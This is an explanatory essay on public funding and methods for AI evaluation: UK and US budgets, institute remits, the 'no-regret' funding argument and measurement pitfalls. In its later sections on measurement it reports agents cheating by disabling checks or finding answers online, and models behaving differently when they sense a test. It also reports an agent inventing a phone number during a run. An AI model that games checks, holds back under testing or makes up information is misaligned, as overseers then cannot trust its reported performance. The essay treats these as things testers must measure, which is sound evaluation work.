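# Public Funding of AI Evaluation and Testing: Does One Investment Serve Both Everyday Reliability and Catastrophic Risk?

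## What AI evaluation consists of and who pays for it

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does reliably. A tester sets the system a task under known conditions, records the output and scores it against a fixed criterion. The system may be a model alone, such as the language model behind a chatbot, or an agent, which is a model connected to tools (a browser, a code editor, a payment account) so it can carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. Companies run evaluations before releasing a product, and some buyers run them before buying one. Since 2023 governments have also run them, mostly on the newest and most capable models.

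Governments fund AI evaluation for two purposes. The first is to test everyday reliability, which means checking whether AI tools do ordinary jobs correctly and treat people fairly. The second is to assess catastrophic risk, which means checking whether a model could seriously help someone planning a biological or cyber attack, or could escape the control of the people running it. Official usage tends to emphasise safety in a broad sense. When the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up a state testing body, its paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined evaluations as "thorough assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties". That definition covers biased outputs as well as weapons, but not whether a tool for reading invoices reads them correctly.

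### Capability, propensity and reliability

A capability test measures what a system can do at its best. For example, a tester gives a model the source code of a program with a known security flaw and checks whether the model finds the flaw in any of ten attempts. A propensity test measures what a system tends to do when it has a choice. The tester might give an agent a job that it could finish faster by opening a file its instructions put off limits, and count how often it opens the file. A reliability test measures how consistently a system does something it is known to be capable of. The tester has an agent book the same flight a hundred times, with small changes in the wording of the request, and counts the correct bookings.

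Capability and reliability can come apart sharply on the same data. Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, while the chance of success every time is *p*^*k*. With *p* at one half and five attempts, the first figure is about 97% and the second about 3%. Someone looking for a way into a computer network may need only one success and can keep trying, so the first number matters for the hazard. A travel firm whose customers each get one attempt cares about *p* itself, and a process that chains five such steps together succeeds only 3% of the time. (Real attempts are seldom independent. An agent that misreads one format of date will probably misread it every time.)

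An evaluation's result also depends on what it scores. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said in the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026) that earlier methods checked only whether an AI agent had booked the right flight at the end. An agent that made a serious mistake along the way would still pass, and only an examination of every step would catch the mistake.

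Testers use several forms of evaluation, most of which can serve more than one of these ends. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets testers compare many models on one scale. In red-teaming, people or other AI systems try to make a system misbehave. A human uplift study compares people who do a task with AI help to a control group who do it without. A field trial follows a system in real use, for instance in a hospital department, over weeks or months. In an audit, an outsider examines a developer's records, controls and test results against a stated standard, and may do no new testing.

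### The components of the infrastructure

Each test relies on what the field calls evaluation infrastructure. This consists of methods for designing and scoring tests, the tasks, software that runs a model through the tasks and logs what happens, computing power, trained staff, access to the models, and an institution that can employ the staff, sign agreements with developers and keep secrets.

A government can buy testing software, secure premises and a computing cluster once, though each needs maintenance. A well-described method costs little to reuse. Test tasks need replacing because they become too easy for newer models and developers' training data may come to include the answers. Replacing them is a yearly cost, as are salaries, rented computing and charges for using commercial models.

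In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation, budgets for research staff, software developers, administrators, policy experts who deal with industry, computing staff, computing resources, and overheads such as travel and office space. Nearly all of these costs recur. Computing alone would take millions of dollars a year, even though evaluators can use models that others have already trained and so avoid the tens or hundreds of millions that building a large model can cost. The proposal estimates that a prototype laboratory with dozens of staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full laboratory, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre with roughly 700 staff and about $130m a year.

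Some public bodies also fund outside research. In the UK, Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* described a £5m programme with grants of up to £200,000, enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant size. The programme's subjects included both the misuse of AI and the protection of critical systems from failure.

### Public budgets

The largest funding figures are British. An opinion piece in Mint in September 2026 called the UK's testing body, now named the AI Security Institute (AISI), the best-funded agency in the world for testing cutting-edge models, though it is a directorate of DSIT, not a separate agency. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the government's settlement of June 2025 gave AISI £240m of the £2bn for a wider AI plan. That October, DSIT (2025) published the yearly funding: £66m in the financial year 2025/26, then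 £60m in each of the four years to 2029/30. In a footnote, DSIT describes the money as enough "to maintain current operations". But with inflation at 2% a year, £60m in 2029/30 would buy what about £56.5m bought in 2026/27.

The same table also lists the National Measurement System, the programme behind the UK's physical measurement standards. Its funding rises from £130m in 2025/26 to £145m in 2029/30. Over the four years from 2026/27 it gets £558m, more than twice AISI's share. Although AISI is large for an AI testing body, its funding is modest compared with what the UK already spends on measurement in general.

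On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120m for AISI to pay for testing, research and the development of technical standards. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirmed that the Budget included the sum. The Treasury did not say over what period the money would be spent. If all of it is spent by the end of 2029/30, AISI's total for the four years rises from £240m to £360m, an average of £90m a year. If the spending runs longer, the yearly increase is smaller.

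In the United States, the testing centre sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The centre received $10m in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's July 2026 report *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is less than the Federation of American Scientists' estimate for a prototype. The statement accompanying the appropriation, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *fy26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, directs "no less than" $55m to NIST's AI research and measurement science but only "up to" $10m to the centre. A letter from members of the House of Representatives, posted as ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), appears to treat the $10m as part of the $55m. If so, NIST has at least $45m for AI measurement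 outside the centre. NIST's total budget is $1.85bn.

Estimates of the funding gap between the two countries vary. The Associated Press put AISI's budget at about eight times the US centre's allocation, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, put AISI's funding at almost six times the centre's. At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, £60m is $78m, which is closer to the Associated Press's ratio. Neither ratio includes the rest of NIST's AI work or the £120m.

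Congress may raise the American figure. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill to give the centre a basis in law, and the version that FedScoop described in July carried $20m a year. Obernolte said the centre needed closer to $100m, but he withdrew a committee amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would require. By mid-September the House had not voted on the bill or the AI measures that accompanied it. Obernolte told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that they could be combined into one bill for a vote in December. On 24 November *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, put the sum in the bill at $100m a year for 2027 to 2029, and said that House Republicans hoped to pass it before a Democratic majority takes over on 3 January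 2027. The higher figure may mean that the sponsors have revived the amendment, but a foreign newspaper's summary is weak evidence of what an American bill says. Even if the bill becomes law, it would only authorise the spending, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

Elsewhere, spending on evaluation is harder to separate from other costs, which makes it hard to compare with AISI's £60m. The European Commission's AI Office, which began work in 2024, tests models as part of enforcing the EU's AI Act, so its spending on evaluation is mixed with the cost of regulation. Singapore made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its national AI safety institute, and the centre's funds also support other work on trustworthy technology.

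### Private money

Private spending is even harder to count because developers test their own models while building them and usually do not report the cost separately. DSIT observed in 2023 that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, where governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. It gave two reasons for the state to pay: external tests should be free of commercial pressure, and some tests related to national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

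One developer contribution does have a stated value. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, have pledged up to £200m in credits for the use of their models to a new British AI Biosecurity Lab, which HM Treasury announced alongside AISI's extra money. The credits are not cash, though their face value is more than three years of AISI's original budget. The lab's task is to detect biological threats with AI rather than to test the models.

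Charitable donors support some independent evaluators, including METR, a California nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Proposals to bring philanthropy into the public system include a NIST Foundation, which could collect private donations for the agency's work. The Federation of American Scientists judged that such a foundation would not supply technical capacity on the scale required. Donations and credits are also a poor basis for salaries because the giver can choose to stop them.

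### How the institutes' remits changed

No budget line for the UK or US institute separates money for everyday reliability from money for catastrophic risk. The split depends on each institute's remit, which both governments have changed more than once. The UK formed its AI Safety Institute from the Frontier AI Taskforce in November 2023, around the time of the international summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. DSIT's founding paper set four priorities for evaluation: capabilities that criminals or attackers could misuse; effects on society, including discrimination, privacy harms and psychological effects; the strength of a system's safeguards; and loss of human control. The institute was to inform regulators but not act as one, and it was not to declare any system safe. The Biden administration set up a US AI Safety Institute within NIST around the same time. In November 2024, the two countries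 joined the EU, Singapore and six other governments in an International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

Governments then began to drop "safety" from the institutes' names. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and his department said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which removed part of the everyday side of its original remit. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (June 2026) recounted that change and reported that officials had halted the centre's public reports. The network's members also dropped the word, and in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation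 and Science. In autumn 2026 the American centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's general AI page, now uses the term too. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House.

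Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration now treats model safety as a matter of national security, and that this overshadows risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His criticism is about priorities, and the wider spending is more mixed than the names suggest. NIST still funds general AI measurement outside the centre. In Britain, the Treasury's October package put £60m into a procurement scheme that covers the health and care system as well as AI security, assurance and safe adoption. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the UK's AI minister gave AISI a significant role in shaping technical standards, which could apply to ordinary products as easily as to dangerous ones.

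Whether one programme can serve both everyday reliability and catastrophic risk depends on how much the two have in common. If they need different tasks, experts and kinds of access, every change of remit moves money from one to the other, and a government that wants both has to pay twice. If they share most of the infrastructure, the institute's stated focus matters much less.

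## The argument that one investment serves both outlooks

People who disagree about where AI is heading often agree that governments should pay for more testing. Their disagreement is between two forecasts. According to the catastrophic-risk outlook, AI may soon become capable of mass harm or escape human control. According to the gradual-change outlook, AI will spread slowly and do harm mainly through ordinary failures and misuse. The dual-purpose argument is that public spending on evaluation is worthwhile whichever forecast turns out to be right. It has four premises:

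1. The forecasts disagree, and evidence will not settle the matter soon.
2. People with either outlook need to know what AI systems actually do.
3. The same spending can supply much of that knowledge.
4. Markets will not supply enough of it.

If all four hold, a government can fund testing without first deciding which forecast to believe. Versions of this reasoning are common in American policy circles. Dean Ball, lead writer on the White House's AI Action Plan, argued in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that many measures against catastrophic risk also make products more reliable. Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* favours policies that are "robustly good across as many timelines as possible".

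### Why the forecasts will not converge soon

Two works from April 2025 have come to represent the two outlooks. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow the path of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity.

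Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research will end the dispute, because the two camps differ in how they weigh evidence as well as in their conclusions. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, takes a similar view in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, which would overturn the other side's assumptions about what AI cannot do.

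The camps also disagree about how quickly people are adopting AI today. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that one side points to ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. They reply that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They add that each side seems to become more certain as more data comes in.

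Another reason to expect slow progress is that the two camps seem to agree on much about the near future. Members of both looked for strongly held disagreements about it at a two-day workshop in July 2025 and found none, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk that November. Evidence shifts the odds between two forecasts only if they gave it different probabilities. If both gave an event an 80% chance and it happens, the odds are multiplied by 0.8/0.8, or 1, and don't change. So the next few years may reveal little about which forecast is right, but a government has to set its testing budget now.

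### What each side needs to know

People who fear catastrophe want hazard tests, including tests of whether a model can carry out AI research by itself, while people who expect gradual change care more about everyday reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email filters or checks on people who order biological materials. They are therefore keener to learn how criminals actually use AI. They find a "striking dearth of knowledge" on this subject, and testing a model in a laboratory would not supply that knowledge.

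A recent experiment gives a sense of how far one test can answer both sets of questions. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) told an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Three of the researchers work at AISI. Kapoor and colleagues say in the blog version that the project's members hold "a range of expectations about the future of AI".

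The agent succeeded, though a person had to step in once when it forgot where certain credentials were. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review process. Building the app cost $25, but the whole run cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent checking whether Apple had finished its review.

This run is useful to both sides. It gives early warning that agents could flood app stores with spam, and the team told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing. It also shows a company that wants an agent to fill in forms that the agent may make up an answer. But a single run cannot show how often that happens. Kapoor and colleagues designed the method to find the most an agent can do, so they let people help it past incidental obstacles, such as the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. A reliability tester would have to count getting stuck on many of those obstacles as a failure,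 because customers would run into them too. Both purposes can use the same software and analysis of the agent's logs, but the reliability tester still has to pay for many more runs.

### Why markets supply too little testing

A public good is something that many people can use at once and that its supplier cannot easily withhold from those who do not pay. Testing methods fit this definition well. Once a tester publishes a good way to score an agent's work step by step, anyone can copy it, so the tester recovers little of the cost of developing it.

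Test results can have the same problem. Suppose a trial of an AI tool for reading scans costs £50,000 and its results would be worth £5,000 to each of 40 hospitals (these figures are invented). The trial is worth £200,000 in total, but no single hospital would pay for it. The hospitals could share the cost, but each would do better to wait for the others to pay. A tester could sell the results in confidence, but then hospitals that had not bought them might pay to repeat the trial. The tool's developer has a reason to pay for the trial, since good results help sales, but it also has a reason to withhold bad ones.

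Most of the people who benefit from a test for dangerous capabilities are not the developer's customers. If a test leads a developer to fix a model that could help someone spread a disease, everyone who might have caught the disease benefits. Neither the developer nor its customers have reason to pay for all of that benefit.

The argument is weaker for some everyday tests. A firm that checks whether an AI tool reads the firm's invoices correctly keeps most of the benefit and will often pay for the check itself, so public money would partly replace private money. The case for public funding is stronger for shared methods and for comparisons between widely used products.

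Narayanan and Kapoor make the public-good argument about AI literacy and open data in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Applying it to testing requires the extra steps above. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI support the same policy for a different reason. They want governments to test models themselves and to subsidise independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, because doing so builds the expertise a government would need in an emergency.

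### The joint statement of November 2025

The Asterisk statement is the best evidence that people with both outlooks value testing. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen then revised it with Narayanan and Kapoor until they were satisfied it represented their views.

They agreed that independent auditors should regularly evaluate the safety of the most advanced AI systems, during and at the end of training. They also wanted developers to be open about their safety measures and the law to protect independent researchers and whistleblowers.

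They agreed that governments should build the technical expertise to track what AI can do and how widely people use it. They also saw a role for governments in evaluating models, especially where national security is involved.

They also called for measures that would show which of their two forecasts is more accurate before the outcome is clear, and said they were working on some together. Narayanan and Kapoor had already described one candidate. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs tests on AI agents, into an early-warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field.

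The two groups still disagree about what high benchmark scores would mean. Both thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems would outscore the best human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They also agreed that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor think these benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. A system could therefore beat people at SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and still be unable to replace software engineers. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but considers it smaller. It treats some benchmarks, including RE-Bench and HCAST, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

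This dispute affects what a shared programme should fund. If it funded more tests of the same type, each group would interpret the new scores in its own way. Testing the same systems on a benchmark task and on its real-world equivalent would measure the gap in performance, which is what the groups disagree about.

The statement offers limited support for public spending because it does not discuss budgets or who should pay the auditors. A handful of researchers wrote it, and they cannot speak for everyone who shares their outlook.

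### Two meanings of "no-regret"

Supporters of this type of spending often call it a no-regret policy. The phrase usually means that the policy's benefits exceed its costs under every forecast considered. It can also mean that no other choice would have done better under any forecast, which is a much harder standard to meet. Decision theorists define "regret" as how far a choice falls short of the best one available under the forecast that turns out to be true, so a policy that met the stricter standard would have zero regret under every forecast.

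Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase more loosely, to mean policies that "will help regardless of the future of AI". Their examples include early-warning systems, technical expertise in government and research on AI risks. But a policy that helps can still cost more than it is worth.

In an invented example, a government has 100 to spend on one of three programmes. Tests for hazards alone bring benefits of 300 if the catastrophic-risk outlook is right and 40 if the gradual-change outlook is right. In the same order, everyday tests alone bring 60 and 200, and a shared programme brings 240 and 160. The table shows each benefit minus the cost of 100, then compares each programme with the best one under the same outlook.

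| Programme | Net benefit if catastrophic-risk outlook is right | Net benefit if gradual-change outlook is right | Regret if catastrophic-risk outlook is right | Regret if gradual-change outlook is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard tests only | 200 | −60 | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Everyday tests only | −40 | 100 | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Shared programme | 140 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| No programme | 0 | 0 | 200 | 100 | 200 |

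The shared programme is the only one that earns back its cost under both outlooks, so it is a no-regret policy in the usual sense. Under each outlook, however, a specialised programme would have done better, so the shared programme does not meet the stricter standard of having no regret at all. Its advantage is that its largest regret, meaning its shortfall from the best programme under a given outlook, is only 60.

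A government willing to put a probability *p* on the catastrophic-risk outlook can instead compare expected benefits, which are 40 + 260*p* for hazard tests, 200 − 140*p* for everyday tests and 160 + 80*p* for the shared programme. On these figures, the argument works best for people who are unsure which outlook is right, because the shared programme has the highest expected benefit when *p* is between about 0.18 and 0.67. Someone who puts the probability at 5% should still prefer everyday tests (193 against 164 for the shared programme), and someone who puts it at 90% should prefer hazard tests (274 against 232).

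Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to reason from. The regret figures do not use probabilities, but they depend on estimates of benefit, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the effects of AI policies deeply uncertain too.

The example also depends heavily on transfer, the degree to which results and methods from one kind of testing are useful for the other. If transfer is weak and the shared programme's benefits fall by half, to 120 and 80, the programme loses 20 under the gradual-change outlook. It then does not have the highest expected benefit at any value of *p*.

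Even a smaller fall can undermine the case for sharing. A government could instead divide its money equally between separate hazard and everyday programmes. If half the money buys half the benefit, the two programmes together bring 180 under one outlook and 120 under the other. A shared programme that brought 168 and 112 would still earn back its cost under both outlooks, and its supporters could fairly call it no-regret, but the government would do better under both by keeping the programmes separate.

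Winter and Bullock make a different argument, closer to the case for buying insurance. They accept that the policies they recommend will be mostly redundant if AI progress levels off. They would support a measure even if there were a 95% chance that the money would be wasted, because the remaining 5% covers what may be the most important invention in history. At those odds, a measure is worth funding in expectation if its benefit, when the money isn't wasted, is more than 20 times its cost. The benefit may well be that large, but the argument assumes a real possibility of an AI transition on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years. Someone who rejects that assumption has much less reason to spend.

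### Objections

Critics could object that one side will take money meant for both. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI safety research focuses too much on harmful capabilities, and British ministers have removed bias from AISI's remit. In the example, a shared programme that tests only for hazards brings 40 under the gradual-change outlook instead of 160. A government could guard against this by reserving part of the budget for each purpose and publishing what it spends. Neither the UK nor the US does so for its institute, so it is hard to detect whether one side is taking the other's share.

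A related worry is that a government with better tests will look for reasons to restrict AI. Winter and Bullock call this a legitimate concern. They reply that evaluating a model does not in itself give officials power over it, and that elected politicians should supervise any agency that has such power. Their reply answers part of the objection, but it depends on how well the politicians supervise.

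Others may doubt that a compromise programme can do either job well. Narayanan and Kapoor have themselves warned against compromise in AI policy, saying that mixing the two outlooks risks an inconsistent "hodgepodge". Their warnings concern conflicting beliefs and policies. For example, limiting who can build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence but would also concentrate the market in fewer companies. Testing rarely creates such a conflict, because a study of hospital software does not make a study of cyberattacks less accurate, and Narayanan and Kapoor call compromise on research funding "healthy". But the two kinds of study still compete for money and staff, and a government should run them separately if they share too little.

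The same money might also do more good elsewhere. If misuse is best stopped outside the model, a government could spend its 100 on securing hospitals and power grids. Suppose this brought benefits of 260 and 220 under the two outlooks. The shared testing programme would still earn back its cost under both, but it would be the worse choice in each case. A policy can be no-regret in the usual sense and still have this problem, because the term only compares the policy with doing nothing.

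Supporters of testing reply that the sums are small. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the US testing centre needs at least $84m a year to carry out its tasks under the AI Action Plan, and compares this with the price of a single F-35A fighter jet. Transformer reports that the centre now has about $15m a year, including $5m from a two-year, $10m loan from a federal technology fund. The comparison shows that the government can afford the increase, but not that testing is the best use of the money.

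A better reply is that testing can make other defences more effective by showing where they are needed. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, accept that tests before a model's release could give defenders more time to prepare if the tests are done well. That benefit depends on someone acting on the results.

Finally, better tests may speed up development of the capabilities they measure. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. This requires tasks, an environment to attempt them in and an automatic score. A benchmark provides all three. Kapoor and colleagues point out that leading evaluation platforms such as Harbor are already used for training too. They also cite the statistician David Donoho, who called benchmarks the "secret sauce" behind 50 years of progress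 in machine learning.

How much this matters depends on the outlook. If AI is heading towards catastrophe, faster progress leaves less time to prepare. In the example, harm worth more than 140 would outweigh the shared programme's net benefit under that outlook. If change is gradual, faster progress may be welcome, although training to a test can make products worse. For example, a model that always guesses when unsure will score higher on multiple-choice medical questions, but guessing is harmful when a doctor relies on its advice.

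Public tests may speed up AI development only slightly, because developers already build training tasks that resemble benchmarks. Public testers can reduce this effect further by keeping their tasks private, or by using a few long tasks that experts judge by hand, which give developers no automatic score to train on. These precautions make the tests less useful for everyday purposes, since buyers comparing products need scores that are cheap, public and easy to repeat.

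## Measurement methods common to every kind of test

Measurement methods are the part of a publicly funded testing programme most likely to serve both outlooks. One tester may want to know whether a model can find security flaws in software, and another whether a chatbot gives an energy supplier's customers correct answers about their bills. Both have to define the quality they want to measure, choose tasks, set up the model, run the test, score the answers, estimate the error and report the result, and the same mistakes can spoil either test.

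### Defining the quality and choosing tasks

"Good at finding flaws" could mean spotting an error in ten lines of code or searching a large program with no hints. "Correct answers about bills" could mean that the chatbot quotes the right tariff or that the customer pays the right amount. If the tester leaves the definition vague, the test still produces a score, but readers will interpret it differently.

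*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. The study searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

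Choosing tasks is a sampling problem, because a score applies to a wider class of tasks only if the chosen tasks represent that class. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, the creators took all their tasks from data that was easy to get, and in another 27.0% they took some that way. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, which use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on those questions does not predict how well it handles larger numbers. A hazard test built from old hacking competitions could mislead in a similar way, and so could a billing test built from the supplier's own FAQ.

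These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

A model's training data may also include the test tasks, which inflates the model's score. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* listed the programme's first subjects as quantum science, genomics and video for public safety.

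### Whether benchmarks measure what their labels promise

Social scientists check construct validity partly by comparing tests with one another. Two tests that measure the same trait should rank people in much the same order, while tests that measure different traits should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models through 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings on the 48 that gave usable results.

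Benchmarks for reasoning correlated with one another, but often just as closely with benchmarks for knowledge. Many pairs of safety benchmarks had correlations near zero or negative, even when both had the same label, such as bias, refusal of harmful requests or detection of unsafe content.

BBQ, a widely used bias test, can also reflect how well a model reasons. One question describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than they matched rankings on other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so a buyer could mistake better reasoning for less bias.

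The format of a test also affected the rankings. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement between their rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Two tests can therefore produce similar rankings partly because both use multiple-choice questions.

"Safety" may cover several separate qualities, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Either way, a government that averaged the benchmark results into one safety score would have trouble saying what that score meant.

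### Setting up the model

Elicitation is the work of bringing out what a model can do, for instance by rewording prompts, adding tools or letting the model work longer on each problem. Too little elicitation in a hazard test can make a dangerous model look harmless. In a consumer test, too much can overstate how well the model will work for customers, because a specialist's carefully worded prompts may get better answers than customers' own prompts will.

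The main international guidance on this is *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is written for third-party evaluators, who neither built the system nor plan to buy it. The guide treats elicitation as necessary for testing both everyday reliability and catastrophic risk, but recommends that tests of everyday reliability match the conditions of real use.

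A tester who tries many prompts and reports the best score will exaggerate the model's ability, because some of the improvement applies only to the tasks used to compare the prompts. The guide therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three sets: two to five tasks for a first look, 70–80% of the tasks for trying out settings, and the remaining 20–30% left untouched until the final run. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a tester with thousands of tasks can hold back a larger share.

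Test results can also depend on which company hosts the model, because some hosts run a compressed version or limit how much text the model can take in at once. A hazard test on a weakened copy could miss a real danger, and a consumer test on the full version could overstate the performance customers will get.

The harness, the software that connects a model to the tasks, can change a score greatly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model carries from step to step.

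The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other developers' models. For a hazard assessment, the higher score is probably more useful, since a determined attacker would use the best tools. A company buying the model needs a score from the set-up it will use, which may differ from both set-ups tested.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave differently when something in its input suggests that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Its score would then describe behaviour that people won't see in use. In a hazard test, a model that holds back would seem less capable or better behaved than it is. In a consumer test, a chatbot might check a bill more carefully when the question reads like an exam than when a customer types it in a hurry.

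Some models write out their reasoning, and testers can search this reasoning for remarks about being tested. But the International Network warns that a model may be aware of the test without mentioning it, and measuring this unstated awareness is an open research problem. The guide says evaluators should report any awareness they find and discuss how it might have affected the results.

A tester can also give the model the same task with and without the suspicious details and compare the answers. This is probably easier for everyday tests, because the supplier has thousands of real customer messages to copy. Real requests from people planning an attack are harder to get, so hazard tests are more likely to look artificial.

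### Scoring the answers

Many tests have fixed answers that software can check, but long answers need a judge, which is often another language model. Using the same judge for every model makes the scores comparable but doesn't make them accurate. The network's guide says testers should check the judge's decisions against human decisions on a representative sample.

Suppose a judge correctly flags 95% of the answers it is looking for and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If a chatbot answers 80% of billing questions correctly, the judge will flag 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10%, or 78%, as correct, which is close to the true figure. If only 5% of a model's answers would help an attacker, the same judge will flag 0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 10%, or about 14%, as harmful, which is nearly three times the true figure. The method for checking a judge is the same in both tests, but the hazard test needs a judge with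 a far lower false positive rate.

Mistakes in the answer key can do similar damage. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes errors in a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench. When the key marked a confident agent's correct answer wrong, the agent looked overconfident. After the researchers removed tasks with known errors, nearly every agent seemed better at predicting its own success.

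Testers also have to decide how to score cheating. An agent may find the answers online or disable the check its work was supposed to pass. Suppose that in 100 attempts an agent succeeds honestly 60 times, cheats 20 times and fails 20 times. Its success rate is 80% if cheating counts as success, 60% if it counts as failure and 75% if the tester leaves those attempts out.

In June 2026 METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and said the figures were not robust. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. An energy supplier would want to count cheating as failure, since the customer's bill would still be wrong. Someone assessing cyber risk might want to study the same attempts, because getting round checks is a skill that attackers use.

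### Statistical error

Even a well-designed test only estimates a model's true accuracy, because it has a limited number of questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score will contain the true accuracy in about 95% of such tests.

For a score of 80% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, so the range is about plus or minus 7.8 points. On 1,000 questions it falls to about 2.5 points. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, which is expensive when experts have to write each one. If a tester with 100 questions keeps only 25 for the final run, as the advice on elicitation allows, the range widens to nearly 16 points either way. (The formula is also unsuitable for very rare failures: if a test finds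 none, it gives an error of zero.)

Related questions make the error larger. If five questions concern the same bill, a chatbot that misreads the bill may get all five wrong. The same can happen in a hacking test with five tasks on the same piece of software. If results within each group of *m* questions have a correlation of *r*, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). With 20 groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is √3, and the margin of error for a score of 80% grows from 7.8 points to about 13.6. The 100 questions then give about as much information as 33 independent ones.

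Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

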